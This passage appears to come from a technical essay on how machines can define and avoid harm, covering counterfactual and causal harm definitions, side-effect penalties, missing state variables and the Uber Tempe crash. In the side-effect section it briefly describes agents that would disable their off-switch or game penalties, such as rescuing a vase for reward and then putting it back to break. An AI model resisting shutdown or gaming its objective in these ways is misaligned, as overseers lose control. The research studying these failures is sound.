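| Survival rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit compared with no treatment | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm compared with no treatment | 0 | 0.1 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, so a program that maximises survival could choose either. To make it avoid harm, the designer can subtract λ·h from the utility, where h is the harm and λ is the extra weight given to it. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

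Giving a worse score to deaths after treatment 2 works only while treatment 2 is the one that kills. If the patients change so that treatment 1 causes the fatal reactions and treatment 2 is harmless, the survival rates are still equal, but the adjusted score now favours the harmful treatment.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, including the failure sets and costs used in safety engineering. For each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a program that follows it choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm. Retraining the program in the changed environment doesn't help. The theorem requires at least two alternatives to the default and a person whose utility depends to some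 degree on the outcome. A program whose objective subtracts λ·h never chooses a needlessly harmful action if it knows the true causal model. The theorem doesn't show how common the damaging changes are, and it relies on the paper's definition of harm.

Avoiding risk is not a substitute for avoiding harm. In another of their examples, an investor expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, whatever weight it gives to variance, and with a large enough weight it cancels the investment. It treats market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, takes the $10 if λ, the weight it gives to harm, is high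 enough.

The team also applied the formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most on average, a lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%.

However, the formula gives an odd result when either of two causes would have produced the same injury. Suppose two robots are rolling towards the worker, and the first breaks her arm a moment before the second would have. If the first had stopped, she would still have a broken arm, so the formula counts the first robot's harm as zero. Philosophers call this problem *pre-emption*.

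### Asking what caused the injury

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles such cases with a broader notion of cause. It tests whether an action caused an outcome by changing the action while holding some other variables at their actual values. The second robot never actually hit the worker. If we hold that fixed and suppose that the first robot had stopped, her arm would be intact, so the first robot caused the injury.

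Their definition also uses a *default utility* d, which is how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action harms her if both of these conditions hold:

- **H1.** The actual outcome is worse for her than d.
- **H2.** There is an alternative action such that choosing the actual one instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.

It is *strict* harm if a further condition holds:

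- **H3.** The alternative, with nothing else held fixed, would have led to an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

In their main example, a self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead. It would hit the stationary car in 8 seconds, but the system allows the human driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The system therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, which injures him less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and let the default utility be 1.

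H1 holds because Bob's utility of 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence, holding fixed that it did not hit the stationary car. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury. H3 fails because, with nothing held fixed, his utility would have been 0 if the car had kept going. The manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but that there was a good reason for it.

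Bob disagrees because he believes he could have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes "alert the driver" as a possible action, H3 holds for that alternative and the harm is strict. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about which actions were available and what they would have led to, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

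Beckers and colleagues raise the same issue with the example of a woman who pulls a drowning swimmer out of a river and fractures the swimmer's arm. If the only alternative was to let the swimmer drown, there is no harm. If the woman could have rescued the swimmer without injury, whether she harmed the swimmer depends on whether the default is a rescue without injury or drowning.

### Where the two definitions disagree

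The table applies both definitions to several cases. The counterfactual results use the formula above, with the default action in brackets. For the causal definition, the default utility is that of being unhurt or alive, except in the golf clubs case.

| Case | Causal definition | Counterfactual formula |
|---|---|---|
| A robot hits a worker just before another would have | Harm | No harm (stop) |
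| The car steers into the fence | Harm, but not strict harm | No harm (keep going) |
| A man keeps golf clubs that he considered giving to a friend | No harm | No harm (keep the clubs) |
| An officer does not attempt a hopeless rescue | Harm | No harm (attempt the rescue) |
| A patient dies after treatment 1, but treatment 2 would have saved her | Harm | No harm (no treatment) |

The golf clubs example tests whether a definition can distinguish harming someone from failing to help. Both definitions can, but only because the modeller decides that the friend had no claim to the clubs. If he had already paid for them, the default would be that he receives them, and keeping them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues point out that such expectations vary from place to place. A waiter in the United States normally relies on tips, so withholding one may harm him, while in much of Europe it would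 not. The designer of a delivery robot must similarly decide whether people may expect it to call for help when it passes an injured person.

Richens and colleagues argue that a default utility can't always make this distinction. Suppose a thief robs the friend, but would not have dared to if the friend had been holding a golf club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then the man who kept his clubs also harmed his friend, because giving them away would have prevented the robbery.

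Their objection to holding variables fixed is the hopeless rescue, in which a soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy marksmen. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't attempt it, so the second marksman kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first marksman did not fire and suppose that the officer attempted the rescue, neither marksman fires and the soldier survives. The causal definition therefore counts the officer's decision as harm, even though the soldier would have died either way.

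To deal with pre-emption, Richens and colleagues offer a second formula that ignores some of an action's effects. For the two robots, the designer can leave out the fact that the first robot's collision prevented the second, so the formula assigns the first robot the full harm of 0.4. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the freedom is necessary, and give two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Most people would probably agree that the thief harmed his victim but may hesitate to say the same of the shooter, and no formula based only on causal structure can treat the two cases differently.

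The counterfactual formula also depends heavily on the choice of default action. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm, because it compares the doctor's action with itself. Richens and colleagues would use "no treatment" as the default, and argue that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do.

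For a robot that must decide in milliseconds, the counterfactual formula is more practical because it gives a number that the robot can weigh against benefits, and it works for continuous quantities such as speed. The causal definition requires a search through possible actions and sets of variables to hold fixed, which quickly becomes too slow as models grow. It seems better suited to investigating accidents. It is mainly intended to support law and regulation, where the models are expected to be small. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies both definitions to an AI system's internal model, so that they describe the outcomes the system itself predicts.

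### Penalising the loss of options

Both definitions require someone to state how good each outcome is for the people affected. A third approach tries to avoid this by penalising a machine for reducing what can still be achieved. If it breaks a vase, for example, nobody can use the vase again for any purpose. Researchers call such unwanted changes *side effects*.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β·d(s; s′) from the machine's reward at each step. Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access to all N possible states z:

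*d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max{0, R(s′; z) − R(s; z)}.*

R(s; z) describes how easily the machine can get from state s to state z. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the machine can reach z and 0 if it can't. Another version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a robot can move freely around a room with one vase. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach every state. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach the half of the states with an intact vase, so d = 0.5. The new measure was designed mainly to improve on an older one that gave the same penalty for any irreversible change, whether the robot broke one vase or a hundred. It does so only partly. Breaking two vases out of a hundred leaves a quarter of the states reachable, so d = 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999. The penalty for breaking all hundred is therefore only about twice the penalty for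 breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the program walks to a goal. With the initial state as the baseline, relative reachability led the program to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. Weld and Etzioni rule out this situation by assuming that only the program changes the world.

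The next baseline was the state that would have existed if the program had never acted. In another gridworld, a vase was about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the program earned a reward for rescuing it. Several versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so breaking it returned the world to the baseline.

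A *stepwise* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The program also has to simulate what happens next, because some harm is delayed. A vase placed on the belt, for example, is still intact one step later and breaks only when it reaches the end.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the program several auxiliary goals besides its task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward it could still earn for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

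*penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.*

The program maximises its task reward minus λ·penalty/scale, where dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, a program about to be switched off could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on lets it achieve more.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. The program had to avoid wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The full version passed all five tests. Relative reachability, with a baseline of never having acted, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass with their baseline and a penalty for gains. The auxiliary goals were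 random, and five were enough in the crate test. However, the program that passed every test had a perfect model of a tiny world, so the results don't show that random goals would protect people near a real robot.

Relative reachability is also hard to scale because it compares every pair of states. Six variables with 100 values each give 10¹² states and 10²⁴ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative selection of states. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores that can come from smaller AI models, and adjust the penalty's weight as violations occur. In text-based games, their method substantially reduced unethical choices while preserving the reward.

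Researchers now also test side effects in agents based on language models. In *HarvestBench* (2026), the task description never mentions the potential harm to animals, and the agent must use more fuel to avoid it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents doing each other favours that can damage an absent team's work. In scenarios designed as traps, a penalty reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. But the penalty applied to a harm the researchers had already identified, so it does not replace a list of harmful states.

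A more basic weakness of the general penalties is that they treat harmless and harmful changes alike. Suppose a robot's state includes whether a worker's arm is intact and whether a carton is sealed, and the robot can't undo breaking the arm or opening the carton. Either action makes half of the states unreachable, so each gets a penalty of 0.5. A painful knock that leaves no lasting injury gets no penalty in the simplest version, because every state is still reachable afterwards.

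Task rewards solve part of the problem, because a program that earns a large reward for making an omelette will accept the penalty for breaking eggs. For other changes, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback. But people must then judge outcomes, which the approach was meant to avoid. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the baselines in this research are used to measure impact, not to judge performance. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall without knowing that anyone minds.

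### Why labels on states cannot express comparisons

Comparisons between possible runs have been studied in computer security, where they are needed to define privacy. Suppose a care robot must not reveal to neighbours looking through the window whether its patient is ill. It can wait either by the bed or in the kitchen. Here are three ways to program it:

| Program | If the patient is ill | If the patient is well | Keeps the secret? |
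|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waits by the bed | Waits by the bed | Yes |
| B | Waits in the kitchen | Waits in the kitchen | Yes |
| C | Waits by the bed | Waits in the kitchen | No |

A designer cannot protect the secret by marking each trajectory as allowed or forbidden. Programs A and B are private, so the designer must allow all four of their trajectories. These include both trajectories of program C, which gives the secret away, so any labels that allow A and B also allow C.

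Labeling states fails for the same reason, since it is a simpler way of sorting trajectories. Adding more memory doesn't help, because memory records the past of only one run, and the leak is a difference between two runs.

In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for requirements of this kind. While an ordinary property is a set of permitted trajectories, a hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of trajectories. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its trajectories is one of the permitted sets. For the care robot, the permitted sets are those in which the neighbours see the same thing whether or not the patient is ill.

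Judging harm requires a similar comparison, but the second run must differ only in the machine's action and its consequences. For example, a robot in each of two warehouses might pull a worker out of a forklift's path and break her arm, with identical recorded states. In the first warehouse, the driver had not seen the worker and would have hit her; in the second, the driver was about to brake. The robot saved the first worker and harmed the second, but any label based only on the recorded trajectory must be the same in both cases.

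A designer could add a variable for what the forklift would have done, and a label could then distinguish the two cases. No sensor can measure that variable, so its value has to come from a model that predicts the run that did not happen. The safe set similarly classifies a state by the trajectories that a model predicts from it. With a good model, engineers can also check some hyperproperties by simulating two copies of a system side by side. The requirement that neighbours see the same thing in both copies is then an ordinary invariant on pairs of states.

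### What a designer still has to supply

The first requirement is a causal model, and outcome data alone may not be enough to build one. In the medical example, the expected harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that allergic patients are as likely as others to recover without treatment. A clinical trial would show only that 50% survive untreated and 80% survive with the treatment. The harm is 0.2 if all the patients who die after treatment would have recovered without it, and zero if none of them would have. The same range applies to treatment 1, because its survival rate is the same. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so a larger trial would not show where in this range the harm falls. Richens and colleagues note that one can still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

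A designer must also choose a baseline for the comparison. Doing nothing can be a poor one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if it does nothing. Spilling coffee over the passenger makes no difference compared with a crash, so a stepwise penalty ignores the spill. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it suits only driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's proposal for machines that can hand decisions to a person, which compares the machine's performance with what would be expected if it always did so. This baseline depends on having someone available who can decide in time.

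Finally, the model's variables must represent the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a driverless car that obeys traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes people on the pavement. If the car's model has no variable for puddles or wet clothes, the outcome for pedestrians in the model is the same whether or not the car slows down. *Dont-disturb* then has no condition to protect, and the splash counts as neither a loss under the two definitions of harm nor a lost option under the side-effect penalties.

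## Why is it hard to choose the state variables in advance?

The car with no variable for puddles illustrates a weakness of every method described so far. A state summarises a real situation, and several different situations can have the same state. If one of them is safe and another is not, any rule based only on the state will misclassify one of them.

### Two floors with the same state

Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a standing person at 2 metres per second and the gap is 3 metres. On a dry floor it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop and has a metre to spare. On a freshly mopped floor its braking halves, so it needs 4 metres and hits the person at 1 metre per second even if it brakes fully. The state (d, v) is (3, 2) in both cases.

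The designer has to put (3, 2) either inside or outside the safe set. Including it allows the collision on the wet floor, while excluding it means treating every floor as wet, which cuts the robot's permitted speed at any given distance by about 29%. No function of d and v alone can avoid this choice, whether it is a barrier function, a reachability value function, a cost function, or a neural network, because it gives the same output for (3, 2) on wet and dry floors.

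More data doesn't help either. If 5% of encounters in this state happen on wet floors, the most accurate rule classifies the state as safe and is wrong 5% of the time, whether the designer has recorded a thousand encounters or a billion. The designer can use the records to estimate that 5% and set a limit on average risk, but the robot still can't tell which encounters are dangerous.

The missing variable matters only where it changes whether the robot can stop in time. From 2 metres per second, the robot can stop on either floor if the gap is more than 4 metres, and on neither if it is less than 2. So an incomplete description is good enough if no two situations with the same state differ in whether the robot can still avoid harm. But to check this, the designer has to think of the situations that share a state, including those that differ in some fact nobody has listed.

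Adding friction to the state solves the problem in this example, but a single friction value is not enough. A robot on dry tiles heading for a mopped patch needs a map of the friction over the next few metres, and a way to measure it. ISO (2022), in its standard ISO 21448 for road vehicles, describes the scene that a vehicle perceives as an incomplete and possibly erroneous "projection of ground truth".

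### How quickly the combinations grow

Listing every fact that might matter produces too many combinations to test. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the floor is wet, the load is tall or a child is nearby, have over a million combinations (2²⁰). Testing each one for a minute would take about two years without a break. With 30 facts, it would take about 2,000 years.

Reachability grids grow in the same way. A grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has 10¹² cells, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Adding friction as a seventh variable with 100 values would increase that to 400 terabytes.

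*Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) starts with a simple machine, the conveyor belt at a supermarket checkout. The belt has two states and one sensor, but a safety analysis must consider many more states because any moving part could break. As machines become more autonomous, the number of possible actions and situations grows so quickly that nobody can consider them all beforehand. Summers Stay concludes that the machine would have to analyse the safety of its own actions, using a rich model of its surroundings. That may well be right, but someone or something would still have to determine what goes into the model.

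Testers can often manage the number of combinations because many facts don't interact. For example, eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of every pair among 20 true-or-false facts. But testers need a list of facts before they can choose the tests, and this method can't reveal that the list is missing one.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Car manufacturers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO gives the example of a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign, so the car can't respond to it properly. Developers may or may not know about such a gap.

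*Hazardous scenarios* are those that cause the vehicle to behave hazardously. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A car follows another on a dry road | A known type of glare blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | An unusual vehicle that the car happens to handle well | An unusual vehicle that the car fails to recognise |

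*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) states that the goal is to minimize the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. Koopman and Widen describe this as a process that continues until no unreasonable risk remains.

It may seem impossible to measure a risk that nobody can name. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate known scenarios explicitly, but use statistical testing to show that unknown ones pose little enough risk. Suppose hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is then

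*e^(−r·n).*

If events occur at a rate of one per million kilometres, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% after 3 million kilometres. So 3 million kilometres without an event give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per million kilometres, whatever the causes are.

An advantage of the test is that it covers causes no one has thought of. However, the test drives must resemble the journeys the cars will later make, and the testers must recognise harm when it occurs. If they count only collisions, a car that blocks an ambulance will still pass the test.

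Testing is also a slow way to find missing variables. Suppose a car has 1,000 different weaknesses, each of which causes a hazardous event once per billion kilometres. Together they cause one per million. In 3 million kilometres, testers will encounter about three of them. If engineers fix those three, 997 remain and the rate falls by only 0.3%. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* points out that the size of an area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. Fixing one common scenario can therefore reduce risk more than fixing hundreds of rare ones.

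Developers must also keep looking for risks after a car goes on sale. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking how accurately they estimated the remaining risk at release.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Sometimes a machine's model leaves out a hazard that the people working with it know well. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The main account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

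NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual account, describes how Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the class to predict where it would go. The software generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along it. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

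The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, as if she were a new object.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
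| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A cyclist riding along the left lane and a woman pushing a bicycle across it can have the same class and position at a given moment. They differ in their direction of movement, and the sensors had recorded enough positions to calculate that direction. But the software stopped using those positions whenever the object's class changed.

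The car was travelling at 72 kilometres per hour. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, she was about 50 metres ahead. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When the software recognised the emergency, she was only about 23 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop in time.

Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when this second began. She had been looking down at her phone and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 63 kilometres per hour.

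NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and inadequate risk assessment at Uber as one of several contributing factors, so a missing variable does not fully explain the crash. The hazard was also known. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training had prepared them for it. Yet the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian did not include crossing away from a crosswalk.

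After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk and to keep an object's history when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The omission was fairly easy to fix once someone had identified it. Developers would probably find some such gaps earlier if they asked the machine's operators what they encounter.

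### Facts that distances don't describe

A better list of the ways people move would still leave out many of the things that make a household dangerous. A robot handing a bowl of peanuts to a guest has the same position, speed and grip whether or not the guest is allergic. A blanket lying on a box is harmless if the box is a chest but can start a fire if it is a heater.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call this *semantic safety* because it depends on what things are and how they relate. Their other examples include handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and mixing bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen. Switching off a building's electricity may be safe only during scheduled maintenance, which the robot would have to check on a calendar. They argue that it is extremely hard to define a state space that covers both the physical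 and semantic aspects of a scene, and that nobody could list all the constraints.

Semantic hazards also tend to take longer to do harm. A blanket might catch fire an hour after the robot leaves the room, while a collision filter may predict only a few seconds ahead. Sinha and colleagues don't sharply separate physical and semantic safety, since a fire is a physical event and a robot may need to know what an object is to predict how it will move.

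Relations between things add many more facts to the state. Five people and 200 ingredients give 1,000 possible allergies. A room with 100 objects has 9,900 possible facts of the form "this object is resting on that one". Some of these relations are easy to record. For instance, a hospital can give its robot a list of patients' allergies because people already know that allergies matter.

Even when a variable is on the list, the robot may have no way to measure it. A robot without a sense of smell can't detect that milk has gone off. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerously hot glass that looks almost the same as a cold one. A robot can have enough information to pick up the glass and pass it to someone, but not enough to do so safely. The software used in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition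 for simulated household robots, can represent the temperature of objects, but the competing programs receive only colour images, depth measurements and data on the robot's own body.

An experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite shows how much one variable can matter. A robot arm carrying water made an emergency stop in 0.73 seconds with a controller that didn't model the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that did model the liquid took 0.87 seconds to stop the arm, and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A designer who tested the faster stop with an empty cup would have found nothing wrong.

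### Tasks that the designers never saw

The designer of a parcel robot can ignore the temperature of what it carries. If the robot also accepts spoken requests and someone asks it for soup, the temperature matters, and so does the age of the person who will eat it. A new task can change which variables are relevant, as well as their values.

This is why Sinha and colleagues regard general-purpose robots as a new problem. The same robot might cook, fold laundry, repair a car and care for a sick relative. Developers would like it to recognise unfamiliar situations, but its software may use models trained on much of the internet. Developers rarely have access to all the training data, so it is hard for them to say what counts as unfamiliar.

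Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The robot plans a movement in which its arm touches only the lamp, but the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor. They suggest testing robots by changing only the route of the cord, while keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. If the robot behaves the same way whether or not the cord is looped around the handle, it has either missed the cord or failed to work out what the cord will do. A robot that can't see where the cord goes should look from another angle or ask someone.

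Their aim, *open-world safety*, is for a robot to keep meeting its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even if it can't complete its task. They divide this into two questions: whether the constraints the robot is enforcing still express the real requirement in the present situation, and whether the robot still has some way of satisfying them. Reachability analysis addresses the second question but takes the constraints as given. As Tsai and colleagues note, most safety filters assume that somebody has already identified the hazards.

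They also cite two other position papers from 2026 that call for safeguards that account for context. But position papers are arguments, and the household scenarios here are thought experiments. They show convincingly that such hazards exist, but not how often the hazards would injure anyone. A little evidence about where protection fails in practice comes from Tsai and colleagues, who report 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety rules from a walking robot's camera images. The remaining failures occurred because CORE had misunderstood the situation or put a boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary.

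### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

AI researchers ran into these difficulties decades ago, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*. A program that reasons about actions needs a description of what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, to infer that a robot is still holding a parcel after it opens a door, the program needs a statement that opening a door doesn't change what the robot is holding. With 50 actions and 200 facts, it could need up to 10,000 such statements, nearly all of them trivial.

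Logicians later found compact ways to express the general rule that a fact stays the same unless one of an action's listed effects changes it. This rule can help with safety. For example, if a robot wipes up paint and then gets a new task, it should assume that the cloth is still dirty. Tsai and colleagues warn that a robot's memory may drop this fact because the new task doesn't seem to need it. But the rule can lead to false conclusions when the list of effects is incomplete. If the list for "move the lamp" mentions only the lamp, the program will conclude that the pitcher stays on the table, even if moving the lamp knocks it off.

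The *ramification problem*, which Jeffrey Finger named in the 1980s, concerns the indirect effects of actions. Moving a lamp might pull its cord, which pulls a pitcher, which breaks and spills water into a socket. A designer can't attach all these effects to the action "move the lamp", because they depend on what else is in the room. A program can instead derive them from general laws, such as "things that are tied together move together", but it needs a rule for when to stop.

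The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without realising that this brings the bomb out too. The designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its actions. This robot proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is working on another irrelevant proof when the bomb explodes.

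In the 1970s, McCarthy described the *qualification problem*, the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to have its usual effect. Turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or someone has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe. Likewise, full braking decelerates the delivery robot at 1 metre per second squared unless the floor is wet, oily or sloping, the tyres are worn, or a sheet of paper is under a wheel. McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning that assumes as few abnormalities as the known facts allow. This is sensible for making plans, because checking every condition before acting is impractical. It is risky for a safety filter, because a robot that can't detect water will assume that the floor is dry.

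Hayes proposed giving machines a large body of everyday physics, such as the fact that a string can be used to pull but not to push. Summers Stay reports that this approach had some initial success but proved brittle. A program might contain the fact that gasoline causes a fire hazard but return nothing when asked what gasoline has a tendency to do, because nobody has added a rule connecting the two phrases. Language models have largely overcome this weakness and can supply a great deal of general knowledge. But a robot that knows wet floors are slippery may still not know that the floor in front of it is wet.

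### The case for narrow machines and worst-case limits

Engineers can still build safe machines despite this difficulty, because many machines need only a few state variables. In a factory, a fence keeps people out, cleaning schedules keep the floor dry, and a fixed task determines what the robot carries. Situations with the same state are then alike in the ways that matter for safety. Controlling the environment like this is often easier than describing an uncontrolled one. Tsai and colleagues agree that limiting where and how a robot operates can rule out conditions it can't handle.

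Restricting the conditions in which a machine operates limits what it can do, and someone has to maintain those conditions. A fence takes up space and prevents people from working alongside the robot. Keeping the machine within its operational design domain is also hard. Uber's software could be switched on only along mapped routes, but the operators had to judge whether the weather was suitable. If wet floors are outside the delivery robot's domain, the robot has to detect them, so it needs the variable that was missing from its state. Otherwise, the cleaners have to switch it off before they mop, and they may forget.

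Designers can assume the worst case for variables that the machine can't measure, as reachability analysis does. If braking is at least 0.5 metres per second squared, the rule d > v² prevents the collision without a friction sensor. The same rule covers oil, worn tyres, the sheet of paper and causes that the designer has never thought of, as long as braking doesn't fall below that value. This is probably the best reply to the missing-variable argument, because many different causes act through the same few physical effects, and limiting those effects can be enough.

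However, combining worst-case assumptions can greatly increase the stopping distance a robot must allow for. If five unmeasured factors each reduce braking by 20% at the same time, about a third of the normal braking remains, and the robot needs 6.1 metres instead of 2 to stop from 2 metres per second. Real conditions may also be worse than the assumed worst case, for instance if ice forms near an outside door.

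Assuming the worst about some variables makes the task impossible. A robot that assumes every guest is allergic to every food can't serve dinner. Worst cases can also conflict. A robot should be ready to brake hard in case someone steps in front of it, but it should brake gently in case the cup it is carrying contains hot soup. It has to move more slowly from the start to allow for both.

Limits on speed and force reduce injuries whatever causes the contact, whether a wet floor, a person the sensors missed or a software fault. A 50-kilogram robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, but only about 6 at half a metre per second. Sinha and colleagues recommend soft materials for a similar reason.

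The Tempe crash provides some support for this approach. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled while its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the system might have done worse on the road. To brake, it only had to detect that someone was on a collision course, whether or not pedestrians usually crossed there.

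When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's system on and limited its cars to 40 kilometres per hour instead of 72. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 29 metres to 9.

Low speed also has disadvantages. At half a metre per second, the delivery robot takes more than three minutes to travel a 100-metre corridor, instead of 50 seconds. A car that drives very slowly on a motorway is a hazard.

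Limits on speed and force also do little to prevent harms that don't come from an impact. A slow robot with soft hands can still serve peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them, leave a blanket on a heater or mix bleach with ammonia. Its owner could prevent these accidents by forbidding it to cook, clean or look after anyone, but those are the main reasons for having a household robot.

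## Can a state learned from sensor data replace hand-chosen variables?

A household robot's camera records far more than its designer could list as variables. An image of a kitchen shows the blanket on the heater and the cord around the pitcher, even if nobody has thought of a variable for either. Some researchers therefore use a neural network to compute the state from sensor data. This *latent state* is a list of numbers that a safety filter can use in place of the designer's variables, such as positions and speeds.

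### How a latent safety filter works

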